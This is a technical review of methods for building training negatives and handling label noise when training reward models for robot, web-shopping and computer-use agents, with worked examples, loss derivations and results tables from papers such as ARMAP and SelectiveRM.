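The scores run from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, a 2 means a small but insufficient change, and a 3 means good progress that still misses a major requirement or several requirements. A 4 means the result misses a single minor requirement, and a 5 means it meets them all. Lee and colleagues chose this scale after training reward models on different kinds of label in a simulation experiment. Policies that learned from predicted progress scores did nearly as well as those that received the true reward, while policies that learned from predictions of only success or failure did clearly worse. Graded scores also let a near miss get a different label from an attempt that achieved nothing.

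They made more negatives by cutting videos of successes short at an early, middle or late point and keeping the original instruction. *UI-Genie* truncates trajectories in the same way, but here the vision-language model also checks the clipped videos against the scale. The check matters most for late cuts, because the task may already be finished by then. For example, a robot that has put a mug in the sink may spend the last seconds of the video moving its arm away, so a clip without those seconds still shows a finished task.

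The dataset has 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. Lee and colleagues describe all 54,135 as automatically generated, but the three sets also contain original demonstrations and real robot attempts that people scored, so the number of generated negatives must be lower. For the test set, a human annotator watched each video to confirm that the score was justified, and the team discarded examples that didn't pass. Confirming a proposed score is easier than choosing one without help and may let some doubtful scores through, but it is a much stronger check than the training data received.

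Lee and colleagues then tested 22 models and measured the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. Their 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest error, at 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. The same model before training on these data had an error of 0.892. To find out where the improvement came from, they retrained their 4-billion-parameter model without some of the negatives:

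| Training data | Error on the full test set | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No generated negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The RoboArena part of the test set consists of real robot attempts, including failures. The generated negatives greatly reduced the error on the full test set, but made no appreciable difference on RoboArena. All three versions of the model trained on other RoboArena attempts, so they had seen real failures on that robot. The failures in the rest of the test set came from relabelling and clipping, the same methods that produced the training negatives. The table therefore shows that the model learned to judge generated failures on many kinds of robot, but gives little evidence of how well the model judges real failures on robots for which it had seen none.

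Lee and colleagues also used the 8-billion-parameter model to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in its training data. Over 20 trials per task, the arm's success rate at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person gave the rewards. Its success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% with human rewards. With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a commercial model for robotics, the arm reached 10% and 45%. These results are more relevant here than the 0.83 correlation from the simulated tasks, where the simulator supplied the labels. But the reward model had also trained on RoboArena, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the generated negatives.

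Song and colleagues used a similar method, which they call adversarial instruction translation, for computer-use agents. GPT-5.2 receives a short stretch of a successful demonstration and writes an instruction that would be plausible on the same screens but doesn't match what happened. It also explains the mismatch and names the step where it becomes evident, so the reward model can learn to locate errors as well as detect them. In the shop, GPT-5.2 might write "buy the blue shoe in size 10" for an agent that bought size 9, and name the step where the agent selected the size.

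Their dataset has about 53,000 examples. Besides the AgentNet demonstrations and the OSWorld attempts, it includes 7,000 trajectories from ScaleCUA, another mostly successful collection. About half of the AgentNet and ScaleCUA examples are failures, counting the synthetic ones, which implies about 15,000 synthetic failures alongside nearly 16,000 real ones from OSWorld.

Song and colleagues checked the synthetic pairs by hand and kept the good ones. They report that every pair in a selected subset passed a human audit, but their main text doesn't give the selection method or the subset's size. If 20 randomly chosen pairs all pass, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, while 300 passes would lower that limit to about 1%.

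The trained model judged 84.7% of 789 test trajectories correctly, compared with 80.3% for Seed-2.0 Pro, the best commercial model in the comparison. On the real agent attempts, however, Seed-2.0 Pro was more accurate, at 85.1% compared with 82.5%. The trained model's overall lead therefore comes from the portions based on demonstrations, where the failures are synthetic mismatches. As with the robot data, performance on generated failures may overstate performance on real ones.

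Changing the intent also lets the same trajectory appear once with a high score and once with a low one, so a reward model can't score both correctly from the trajectory alone. It could still score them correctly from the intent alone if the generator words its false intents differently from real requests.

The typical error is to write a new intent that the trajectory happens to fulfil. Suppose the agent bought a blue canvas shoe without looking at the returns policy, so the generator writes "buy a blue canvas shoe with free returns". If the shop offers free returns on everything, the purchase meets the request and the negative label is wrong. A model that checks the label against the recorded pages can't detect this. It is therefore much safer to contradict something the record shows, such as the colour on the order page, than to add a requirement that the record doesn't mention.

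*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea earlier to text answers. A language model rewrote a user's request into a related but different one and answered the new version, and that answer was used as a bad response to the original request. The agent equivalent would be to run an agent on "buy a grey canvas shoe" and keep the result as a failure for "buy a blue canvas shoe". This takes another attempt in the environment, but unlike counterfactual relabelling, which produces two intents for one trajectory, it produces two trajectories for one intent, the kind of pair that *ARMAP* uses.

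### Collecting real failures

The most direct method is to run agents on tasks and keep the attempts that fail. These attempts contain mistakes that agents really make, such as misreading a date or getting stuck on a pop-up. The difficulty is telling which attempts failed, since a developer who could do that easily would have less need for a reward model.

One solution is to use benchmarks with scripted checks. OSWorld's scripts were used to label the real failures in Song and colleagues' dataset, but OSWorld has few tasks, so thousands of those failures repeat the same intents. For RoboArena, people compared robot policies on tasks they wrote themselves and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues converted these scores to their five-point scale. This approach covers a wider range of tasks, but a person has to score every attempt.

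Xiao and colleagues used their reward model, rather than scripts or annotators, to judge the attempts. During exploration, the agent proposes ten actions at each step, the reward model scores them, and the search keeps the five best partial trajectories. When a trajectory ends, the reward model classifies it as a success or a failure. Every step of a successful trajectory counts as correct. Some steps of a failed trajectory were probably fine, so the agent makes five new attempts from each intermediate point. The step leading to that point counts as correct if any of the five attempts succeeds.

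This procedure will reject some good steps when the agent is weak. If the agent has a probability p of finishing the task from a given point, all five attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁵. That is about 3% when p is 50% and 33% when p is 20%. In the second case, about a third of correct steps would look like mistakes. The reward model also judges the new attempts, so any systematic errors in how it judges success enter its own training data.

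*PROGRM* deals with partly successful attempts by labelling progress instead of success. For each task, the team compares successful trajectories and extracts the longest series of steps that they share in the same order, called a recipe. The team then matches every trajectory against its task's recipes. A step that matches position k in a recipe of length L gets the label k/L, and later steps keep that label until the next match.

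For the shoe, the recipe might be to search for canvas shoes, open a product page, select blue and click "buy now". An agent that opens the page and gives up would get a final label of 2/4, which is more informative than a plain failure because the first two steps were right. But if an agent skips the third step and buys the shoe in grey, its last action matches the fourth step, so the formula gives it 4/4, the same as a success. Unless the known outcome overrides this label, the model would learn from such near misses to ignore the skipped requirement.

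The team compared the reward model trained on recipe labels with one trained on the same trajectories labeled only as successes or failures. They used each model to train a policy on the WikiHow tasks, then compared the reward model's classifications with the environment's. The model trained only on success or failure was right 73.3% of the time and marked more than half of the failed attempts as successes. The model trained on recipe labels was right 90.7% of the time and marked about 18% of failures as successes. Training on labels from the benchmark's built-in milestones raised accuracy to 94.0%.

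These percentages probably come from different trajectories. The share of true successes in each comparison matches the success rate of the policy trained with that reward model, which suggests that each model scored its own policy's attempts. The policies also differed much less than the reward models did. They completed 58.7%, 59.3% and 62.0% of the 150 test tasks, so the policy trained with recipe labels completed only one more task than the one trained with plain outcomes.

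### Supposed failures that succeed

All four methods can produce an accidental success, a trajectory that the developer labels a failure but that still fulfils the intent. A generator might send the agent to a different product that also meets the request. A program might remove an unnecessary step, or a new intent might describe something the agent happened to do. In a real attempt, the agent may reach the goal in a way that the script doesn't detect.

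In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to follow instructions in a small grid world of coloured shapes. They had examples of instructions paired with states that fulfilled them, but no examples of failure, so they used the states that the agent reached as negatives. This works at the beginning, when the agent nearly always fails. But if the agent later succeeds 60% of the time, about 60% of the supposed failures are successes, and the reward model is trained to classify them as failures.

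They dealt with this by ranking the supposed failures in each batch by the reward model's score and leaving out the highest-scoring ones, which were the most likely to be successes. The developer has to decide what fraction to leave out, and the best fraction changes as the agent improves. The method also depends on the reward model already scoring hidden successes higher than most real failures.

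Hard-negative mining instead keeps the supposed failures that the reward model accepts. Suppose a developer has 1,000 trajectories labeled as failures, of which 50 are accidental successes. If the reward model accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the real failures, it accepts 45 successes and 95 failures. Leaving out these 140 examples reduces the share of wrong labels in the rest from 5% to 0.6%, but it also removes the 95 failures the model could learn the most from. Keeping only the 140 as hard negatives preserves those 95 failures, but 32% of the labels are then wrong.

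The reward model's score can't separate the two groups, because the model gives the same answer for both. Separating them takes other evidence, such as the order record in the shop's database or a human annotator's judgment. A developer who can't check all 1,000 examples may be able to check these 140, where checking is most useful.

Another option is to avoid claiming that the doubtful examples are failures. *CounterAlign* (2026) treats some relabelled examples as unlabelled. Statisticians have a standard way to learn from positives and unlabelled examples without identifying the successes among the unlabelled ones. Let π be the share of successes in the unlabelled set, and let ℓ be the loss that the model would incur on an example if its label were "failure". The average of ℓ over the unlabelled set is then

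E_unlabelled[ℓ] = π · E_successes[ℓ] + (1 − π) · E_failures[ℓ].

The developer can rearrange this to estimate the part that comes from real failures:

(1 − π) · E_failures[ℓ] = E_unlabelled[ℓ] − π · E_successes[ℓ].

The developer first treats every unlabelled example as a failure, then uses known successes to subtract the penalty that the hidden successes contributed. This requires a good estimate of π. It also assumes that the hidden successes resemble the known ones, which is doubtful when they are hidden because the agent took an unusual route. For example, if all the known successes select a colour on the product page and the hidden ones choose a shoe that comes only in blue, subtracting the average penalty for the known successes won't fully correct the error.

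The methods also differ in what they cost and how closely they resemble real failures:

| Source of negatives | Cost | Realism | Certainty of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generator writes or alters the trajectory | Low, with some added cost for running the actions | Genuine observations if the actions run, possibly impossible ones if the generator writes them | Moderate, because a changed action may still lead to success |
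| Rules corrupt a success | Very low, with no model or environment | Real steps, but sometimes in an order that no agent would produce | High for random walks and cuts before an essential step, low for redundant steps |
| The trajectory stays and the intent changes | Low to moderate, with several model calls for each example | Real trajectory, but from an agent that was succeeding at something else | High if the intent contradicts the record, low if it adds something the record doesn't show |
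| Agents make real attempts | High, because each attempt needs an environment and a label | Highest, though limited to the agents and tasks in the collection | High with careful annotators or reliable scripts, low if the developer assumes failure |

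## Training on pairs, and the effect of wrong labels

Chen and colleagues build the reward model in *ARMAP* from VILA 1.5, an open model with 3 billion parameters that takes text and several images together as input. VILA normally generates words, so they add a linear layer that converts its last internal state into a single score, R(x, h).

Chen and colleagues tune the model with low-rank adapters, which keep the original weights fixed and add a small learned correction. A layer with weight matrix W then uses W + (α/r)BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. They set r to 64 and α to 16. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, training adjusts 256,000 numbers instead of 4 million.

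Each environment gets its own reward model. The paper's text describes the training settings as identical across environments, but its appendix lists different ones:

| Setting | WebShop | ScienceWorld | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 2,436 | 4,064 | 37,885 |
| Planned passes through the data | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Training step of the saved model they used | 1,100 or 1,200 | 160 | 1,500 |

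For WebShop, they used the model from step 1,100 for best-of-N and the one from step 1,200 for their other search methods. They don't explain how they chose these steps.

### From comparisons to a loss

The training objective comes from a statistical model of contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a strength pᵢ > 0, and it beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual reward-model loss from this by writing each strength as the exponential of a score. For a success h⁺ and a failure h⁻ at the same intent x, the probability that the success wins is

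e^R(x, h⁺) / (e^R(x, h⁺) + e^R(x, h⁻)) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) = σ(d),

where d = R(x, h⁺) − R(x, h⁻) is the gap between the scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded results most probable. That is the same as minimising the average of

L(d) = −ln σ(d) = −ln σ(R(x, h⁺) − R(x, h⁻)).

Training on pairs uses the *pairwise loss*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

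Suppose the user asked for a blue shoe, and the reward model gives 0.4 to the purchase of a blue canvas shoe and 1.0 to the purchase of a grey one. The gap d is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so the model gives the correct order a probability of σ(−0.6) = 0.35, and the loss is 1.04. The slope of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)), which is −0.65 here. If training could move the two scores directly with a step size of 0.5, it would move each by 0.32, raising the blue shoe's score to 0.72 and lowering the grey shoe's to 0.68. This would correct the order and reduce the loss to 0.67. In practice, training changes the adapter weights, so the scores of other trajectories change too.

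Each pair pushes its two scores apart with strength 1 − σ(d), which is 0.65 in this example but 0.05 once the gap reaches 3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong or barely gets right.

The alternative is to classify each trajectory separately, with a target of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The loss for the same two trajectories is then −ln σ(R(x, h⁺)) − ln(1 − σ(R(x, h⁻))). If the success scores 5 and the failure 3, the pairwise loss is only 0.13, because the order is right and the gap is 2. The classification loss is 3.06, almost all of it from the failure, which should have scored below zero. Chen and colleagues also call their pairwise objective binary classification. The term is accurate there because the model classifies an ordered pair by which member is better, and swapping the members flips the label, as *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy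 Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) explains.

In *ARMAP*'s own comparison, the pairwise version gave better results, but its training doesn't set a score that counts as success. The loss depends only on the gaps between scores for the same intent, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. Best-of-N works without a success threshold because it only compares attempts at one intent, though the best of ten purchases may still not be what the user wanted. But Chen and colleagues also use Reflexion, in which an agent writes notes on a failed attempt and tries again until its score passes a threshold. They had to set that threshold separately for different tasks and policies.

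### Pairs in the wrong order

Suppose that a fraction e of the pairs are the wrong way round, with the failure labelled as the success, and that these pairs are a random sample. Correctly labelled pairs push the gap up with total force (1 − e)(1 − σ(d)), and reversed pairs push it down with force e · σ(d). The forces balance when σ(d) = 1 − e, which gives a best-fitting gap of

d* = ln((1 − e) / e).

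If no pairs are reversed, training keeps pushing the scores apart because no finite gap is best. At an error rate of 2.9%, which Ding measured for relabelled intents that passed two judges, the best gap is 3.5. At 5.9%, the rate with one judge, it is 2.8, and at 15% it is 1.7. The best gap stays positive as long as the error rate is below one half, so with unlimited data the model still ranks successes above failures, but by a smaller margin.

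The loss of confidence doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, but it can matter when a developer combines the score with something else. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues subtracted the number of actions from the score to favour short trajectories. Under that rule, a success that originally scored 3.5 higher than a failure would still beat it if the failure was three actions shorter, but would lose if the original gap was only 2.8.

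Experiments on text answers support the claim that reward models can learn rankings despite many random label errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 comparison labels differed from their noiseless versions, yet the scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out. The noise came from the Bradley–Terry model, which reverses close pairs more often than clear ones, so it was milder than the 33.6% rate implies.

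In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a harsher kind of noise by training an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2 with a share of the labels replaced by random ones. HelpSteer2's labels record how much better one answer is than another on a seven-step scale. A random label reverses the preference about three times in seven, so replacing half of the labels reverses roughly 21% of the pairs.

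| Labels replaced | Pairs reversed, approximately | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy on its hard chat pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 72.8% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 63.6% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Accuracy fell slowly on average but faster on the hard chat pairs, where it was close to chance by the last row. If agent data behave the same way, random errors would most damage a reward model's ability to reject near misses. These results call for caution because Afsharrad and colleagues used a loss designed for graded labels, not the plain pairwise loss, and some of their category results moved erratically. For instance, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 10 points when they increased the share of random labels from 50% to 75%.

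### Errors that follow a pattern

The formula for the best gap applies separately to every kind of pair the model can recognise. Suppose 4% of the intents ask for a complete list, and the generator gets the order wrong in three quarters of those pairs because it accepts incomplete lists and rejects complete ones. Only 3% of all pairs are wrong, but e is 0.75 for list requests. The best gap for those requests is ln(0.25 / 0.75) = −1.1, so the model learns to score incomplete lists higher, and more data from the same generator would only reinforce this error.

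Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. If ρ(x) is the probability that the label on example x is wrong, the expected loss on that example is (1 − ρ(x)) times the loss against the true label, plus ρ(x) times the loss against wrong labels. Where ρ(x) is high, the loss against wrong labels gets most of the weight, even if the average error rate over the whole dataset is low.

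Robustness tests mostly miss errors that all go the same way, such as when a generator misjudges every list request in the same way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard protocol as choosing a fixed share of pairs uniformly at random and swapping their labels. Afsharrad and colleagues did test what they call systematic shift noise, which moves a label one step up or down the scale, and accuracy hardly changed even when they shifted every label. But they chose the direction of each shift at random, so the errors didn't all go the same way, and one step can turn a slight preference into a tie without reversing it.

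### Pairs with no true difference

A reversed pair requires two mistakes in synthetic data, because the supposed success must fail and the supposed failure must succeed. One mistake produces a pair in which both trajectories fail or both succeed. If 2.9% of the positives and 5% of the negatives are wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the pairs divide as follows:

| What the pair contains | Share of pairs |
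|---|---|
| A success and a failure, correctly labelled | 92.2% |
| Two successes | 4.9% |
| Two failures | 2.8% |
| A success and a failure, in the wrong order | 0.1% |

The 5% is only an illustration, because Chen and colleagues don't report how many of their negatives succeed by accident. But when error rates are small, reversed pairs are by far the rarest kind of mistake. Ding's 2.9% and 5.9% are therefore better estimates of how often a positive would fail than of how often a pair would be reversed.

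When both trajectories in a pair fail, task success can't explain why one is labeled higher. The loss still falls as the reward model scores that one further above the other, so training makes the model rely more on whatever other feature separates them. This is an inference from the form of the loss, not an experimental finding.

A simplified reward model shows the effect. Let R = a·s + b·u, where s is 1 if the trajectory completes the task and 0 otherwise, and u is 1 if the trajectory is an original run and 0 if the generator altered it. Training adjusts the weights a and b.

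- In a correctly labelled pair, both features differ, so the gap is a + b. Such pairs fix only the sum, and a model can fit them by checking the task, by spotting alterations, or by a mixture.
- In a pair of two failures or two successes, the gap is b. The loss falls only if b rises.
- In a reversed pair, the gap is b − a. The loss falls if b rises or if a falls.

Each mislabeled pair therefore increases the weight the model gives to detecting alterations. If that weight grows large enough, the model fits all the pairs, including the mislabeled ones. The reassuring result for random label flips assumed that the model has no feature that detects alterations.

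Human comparisons are partly protected from this problem. An annotator choosing between two equally bad answers may pick either, so over many such pairs the labels balance out, and the loss is lowest when the model gives both answers the same score. *ARMAP* always labels the original run as the success and the altered one as the failure, so every such pair trains the model to score the original higher.

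One solution is to allow ties as labels. Afsharrad and colleagues' scale has a category for answers of about equal quality, with two thresholds that training adjusts along with the scores. If the thresholds are at −1 and 1, the probability of a tie is σ(1 − d) − σ(−1 − d), which is 0.46 when the scores are equal and 0.10 when the gap is 3. Training on a tie therefore pulls the scores together. In the simplified model it also pushes b towards zero, so adding ties can reduce the effect of spurious cues, but the developer has to know which pairs are ties.

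### Weighting and correcting the loss

If the generator outputs a confidence for each label, a developer can use it in the loss. One option is to multiply each pair's loss by a weight, so that doubtful pairs affect training less. The weight doesn't change which item in the pair the loss favors, and it doesn't limit the gap between their scores. A *soft label* limits the gap, d, by replacing the loss with −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d), where p is the probability that the order is right. This loss is lowest when d = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.9 for p = 0.95 and 0.6 for p = 0.65.

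Afsharrad and colleagues criticise both versions because somebody has to choose the weights or probabilities by hand. Their own method learns the thresholds between levels of preference from the data. With the same base model and dataset, it misranked 282 RewardBench pairs, compared with 433 for the plain pairwise loss. The average gap on misranked pairs also fell from 3.8 to 0.5, though part of that fall may reflect a smaller scale, since the method includes a penalty that keeps scores from growing. These results show the value of graded labels from people. A generator's stated confidence may be much less informative. In Ding's example, the trajectory apparently didn't fulfil the relabelled request for all open issues. A soft label equal to the less confident judge's score would still train the reward model towards a gap of 1.8 in the wrong direction.

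A *noise-corrected loss* uses an estimate of the overall error rate instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a version developed for training policies directly on pairs:

L_corrected(d) = [(1 − ε) · L(d) − ε · L(−d)] / (1 − 2ε),

where ε is the probability that a pair is reversed. To see why it works, average over the two possible labels. A correctly labelled pair occurs with probability 1 − ε and contributes L_corrected(d), while a reversed one occurs with probability ε and contributes L_corrected(−d). The L(−d) terms cancel, and the rest adds up to L(d), the loss with perfect labels. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels then contain no information.

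The standard correction assumes the same error rate for every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that lets the probability of a flip vary by example, which suits patterned errors better but requires a way to estimate that probability. Neither approach is meant for pairs with no true difference, and the standard correction probably makes them more harmful. It strengthens the push from every pair and relies on pairs with reversed labels to cancel the excess. At a gap of 3 and ε = 5.9%, the push from a single pair rises from 0.05 to 0.11. If both trajectories fail, there is no correct order to recover by averaging, and the extra push goes to the spurious feature.

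Pan and colleagues tested 15 existing methods for handling label noise in reward models on three datasets, after flipping some of the training labels. Their models scored answers one at a time. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers rated for safety, a model trained without any noise handling explained 64% of the variation in the clean test labels. A standard correction of the loss, based on estimated flip rates, raised this to 67%, and the best existing method reached 75%. On HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated for helpfulness, the figures were 9%, 12% and 28%. Correcting for an average error rate therefore gave only a small part of the improvement that the best method gave.

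### Leaving out doubtful pairs

Pan and colleagues' own method, SelectiveRM, did best in that comparison, with 77% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 31% on HelpSteer. It leaves out examples whose labels disagree with what the model predicts for similar answers. For each pairing of a labelled example with a prediction, it adds the distance between the two answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to the disagreement between label and prediction. It then matches a fraction κ of the examples to predictions in the way that gives the smallest total of these sums, and trains on the matches. The best κ was about one minus the noise rate.

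This is the most relevant evidence on training reward models with wrong labels, but the models were small networks trained on fixed embeddings from an existing reward model. A model that tunes its internal representation, as *ARMAP*'s does, could memorise errors more easily. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when the noise follows a systematic pattern. If a generator accepts every incomplete list, for example, similar examples all have the same wrong label, so none stands out as an error.

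The same problem affects estimates of how noisy a dataset is. Pan and colleagues used a tool that flags labels that look inconsistent, and estimated noise of 6% in UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled, and 39% in HH-RLHF, which people labelled. Some of that difference may arise because the model labelled more consistently, not because it was right more often.

Other methods use several models to find doubtful pairs. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models side by side, and each checks the other's choice of pairs in every batch. This should keep either model from reinforcing its own mistakes. But both learn from the same labels, so an error repeated throughout the dataset can affect both.

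Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods for cleaning preference data on four datasets. They trained policies directly on the cleaned pairs, without first training a reward model, and scored the policies' answers with an independent reward model. The most successful method removed a pair if most of six existing reward models preferred the answer labelled as worse.

| Treatment of the pairs | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
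|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove pairs that most of six models dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip pairs that most of six models dispute | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

When the six models voted, removing the disputed pairs helped on all four datasets, but flipping their labels did harm on three. Yeh and Li give two reasons. Some disputed labels were correct, so flipping them created errors, and in other pairs both answers were bad, so neither order was right. They also found that GPT-4o kept about half of the pairs in which it had to prefer one of two harmful answers. The six models tended to disagree on such pairs and so removed more of them. These explanations come from reading samples of 50 pairs, and the experiments measured the quality of a policy, not the accuracy of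 a reward model. Still, they are direct evidence that real data contains pairs with no true difference and that reversing the label doesn't repair them.

For agent trajectories, the distinction suggests judging each one separately against the intent, instead of the usual check of asking a judge which of two is better. The usual check can't reveal that both trajectories failed. With separate judgments, the developer can keep only the pairs in which the positive passes and the negative fails. In the Game of 24, a short program could check every pair by doing the arithmetic. In the shop, the check needs a judge that can see the order page and doesn't make the same mistakes as the generator.

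## What the trained reward models achieved

Chen and colleagues tested their reward models by using the models' scores to guide agents and measuring how well the agents performed. An agent's performance also depends on its policy and the search method, so a better result doesn't directly show how often the reward model judged correctly.

### How the scores guide an agent

Best-of-N returns the attempt with the highest score. Reflexion, in which the policy retries with notes on its earlier failures, returns the first attempt whose score passes a threshold. If ten attempts all fall short, the program returns the last one in WebShop and the Game of 24, but the first one in ScienceWorld.

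Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree in which each node is a state of the environment, such as a page in the shop, and each branch is an action. The policy suggests up to ten actions at each node. The search records how often it has visited each node and the highest score it has found after each action, and it explores branches with high scores or few visits. Because it keeps the highest score rather than the average, a single trajectory with an inflated score can lead it towards the wrong branch.

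### The main results

Chen and colleagues allowed up to 10 trajectories per task in WebShop and ScienceWorld and up to 100 in the Game of 24, but limited Reflexion to 10 in all three. They compared these methods with two baselines that use no reward model. Greedy decoding always takes the policy's most probable output. Single sampling draws one output at random according to the policy's probabilities at temperature 1.

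WebShop gives partial credit for how closely a purchase matches the request, so a score of 60 doesn't mean 60% of purchases were right. The Game of 24 score is the percentage of 100 hard puzzles solved. The four policies were Llama 3.1 (the 70- and 8-billion-parameter versions), Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5 mini (3.8 billion parameters). All four date from 2024 and are much weaker than current models.

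The table gives each policy's average over the three environments:

| Policy | Single sampling | Greedy | Reflexion | Best-of-N | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 38.0 | 37.5 | 43.5 | 46.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama 8B | 27.0 | 28.9 | 31.3 | 34.1 | 32.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.2 | 19.5 | 25.6 | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| Phi 3.8B | 15.2 | 17.5 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 30.0 |

Every policy did better on average with a reward model, and tree search was the best method for every policy except Llama 8B. Reflexion helped least. With Phi, it scored slightly below single sampling on ScienceWorld (9.6 vs. 10.0 on one set of tasks and 7.2 vs. 7.6 on the other). Chen and colleagues suggest that Reflexion requires a policy that can learn from its own mistakes, which small models do poorly.

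The gains varied widely between environments. With Llama 70B, tree search raised the WebShop score from 50.4 under greedy decoding to 66.8, and the share of puzzles solved from 6% to 24%. On ScienceWorld, it raised the score only from 57.2 to 58.2 on the tasks the benchmark calls seen, and from 55.1 to 55.9 on the unseen ones. Phi had more room to improve on ScienceWorld, and tree search raised its score on seen tasks from 9.5 to 28.3.

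Weaker policies gained more relative to their starting scores, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their producing more bad trajectories for the reward model to reject. The pattern does not hold for gains in points over greedy decoding. Averaged over the three search methods, Llama 70B gained 8.8 points, Phi 8.6, Mistral 7.7 and Llama 8B 3.8.

### Comparison with a single sample

The gain from best-of-N over a single sampled attempt measures what the reward model contributed. If the reward model gave out scores at random, best-of-N would return a random attempt, which on average scores the same as a single sample. The gain over greedy decoding is a poorer measure of the reward model because it also reflects the difference between sampled and greedy attempts, and sampled attempts can be better or worse on average. Greedy decoding is still the natural baseline for a developer deciding whether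 to use a reward model at all.

By that measure, the standard reward models helped in all 16 combinations of policy and task set. The gains ranged from 1 point, for Mistral on the Game of 24, to 36.7 points, for Mistral on WebShop. The WebShop gain is so large partly because Mistral scored only 17.7 with a single sample, compared with 37.2 under greedy decoding and 54.4 with best-of-N. Many of its samples probably ended without a purchase. If so, a reward model could produce much of the gain just by scoring completed purchases higher.

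The paper doesn't report how good the best of the N attempts was. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of language models that judge written answers, includes this figure alongside the average of the N answers. In its tests, the average stayed near the score of a single answer as N grew, while the gain from choosing the judge's favourite rose from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40. If S_best is the score of a perfect selector, the share of the possible gain that a reward model captures is

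(S_selected − S_average) / (S_best − S_average).

In the Game of 24, Llama 70B solved 9.6% of the puzzles with a single sample and 19% with best-of-N. The reward model's share of the possible gain depends on how many puzzles had a correct solution among the attempts, which was not reported. If 60 of the 100 puzzles had one, the reward model would have captured (19 − 9.6) / (60 − 9.6), or 19%, of the possible gain. If only 20 had one, it would have captured 90%. A short program could find the real number by checking every attempt.

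### Reward models that selected no better than chance

Chen and colleagues also trained several variants of the ScienceWorld reward model and used each one for best-of-N. They changed the amount of data, the loss, and the pretrained model they started from (VILA, or an older model called LLaVA). They present these results separately from the single-sampling scores. Together, the scores on seen tasks look like this:

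| Reward model | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single sampling) | 53.9 | 24.5 | 18.4 | 10.0 |
| Standard (VILA 3B, pairwise loss, all data) | 57.3 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 20.0 |
| VILA 13B | 61.2 | 34.3 | 26.0 | 19.5 |
| One fifth of the data | 52.1 | 31.4 | 22.6 | 17.9 |
| One twenty-fifth of the data | 50.6 | 29.3 | 21.7 | 13.9 |
| Classification loss | 47.2 | 27.5 | 19.1 | 17.7 |
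| LLaVA 13B | 44.3 | 26.0 | 19.5 | 16.7 |

With Llama 70B as the policy, the last four reward models did worse than single sampling on both sets of tasks. On the unseen tasks, they scored between 43.3 and 50.0, compared with 50.6 for a single sample. With the three smaller policies, all four beat single sampling on both sets.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the method works with very little data, because performance "does not dramatically decrease" with smaller datasets. This is a fair reading for the smaller policies. With one twenty-fifth of the data, only about 160 pairs, Phi still scored 13.9, compared with 10.0 for a single sample. For Llama 70B, however, the standard reward model added only 3.4 points over a single sample, and cutting the data to a fifth removed all of that gain.

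One explanation is that the smaller policies fail in more obvious ways. Even a crude reward model can reject an attempt full of error messages without evaluating the experiment, so it would help the policies that produce such attempts. A stronger policy's failures look more like its successes, so the reward model has to compare them more closely with the intent to choose between them. The pattern fits this explanation, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it.

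A lack of skill alone wouldn't explain the lowest scores. A reward model that had learned nothing useful should score near 53.9, but the LLaVA model scored 9.6 points below that. To do that consistently, it would have to favour some feature that is more common in Llama 70B's worse attempts. For example, if Llama 70B's failed attempts tend to be longer, a reward model that favoured long trajectories would tend to choose them.

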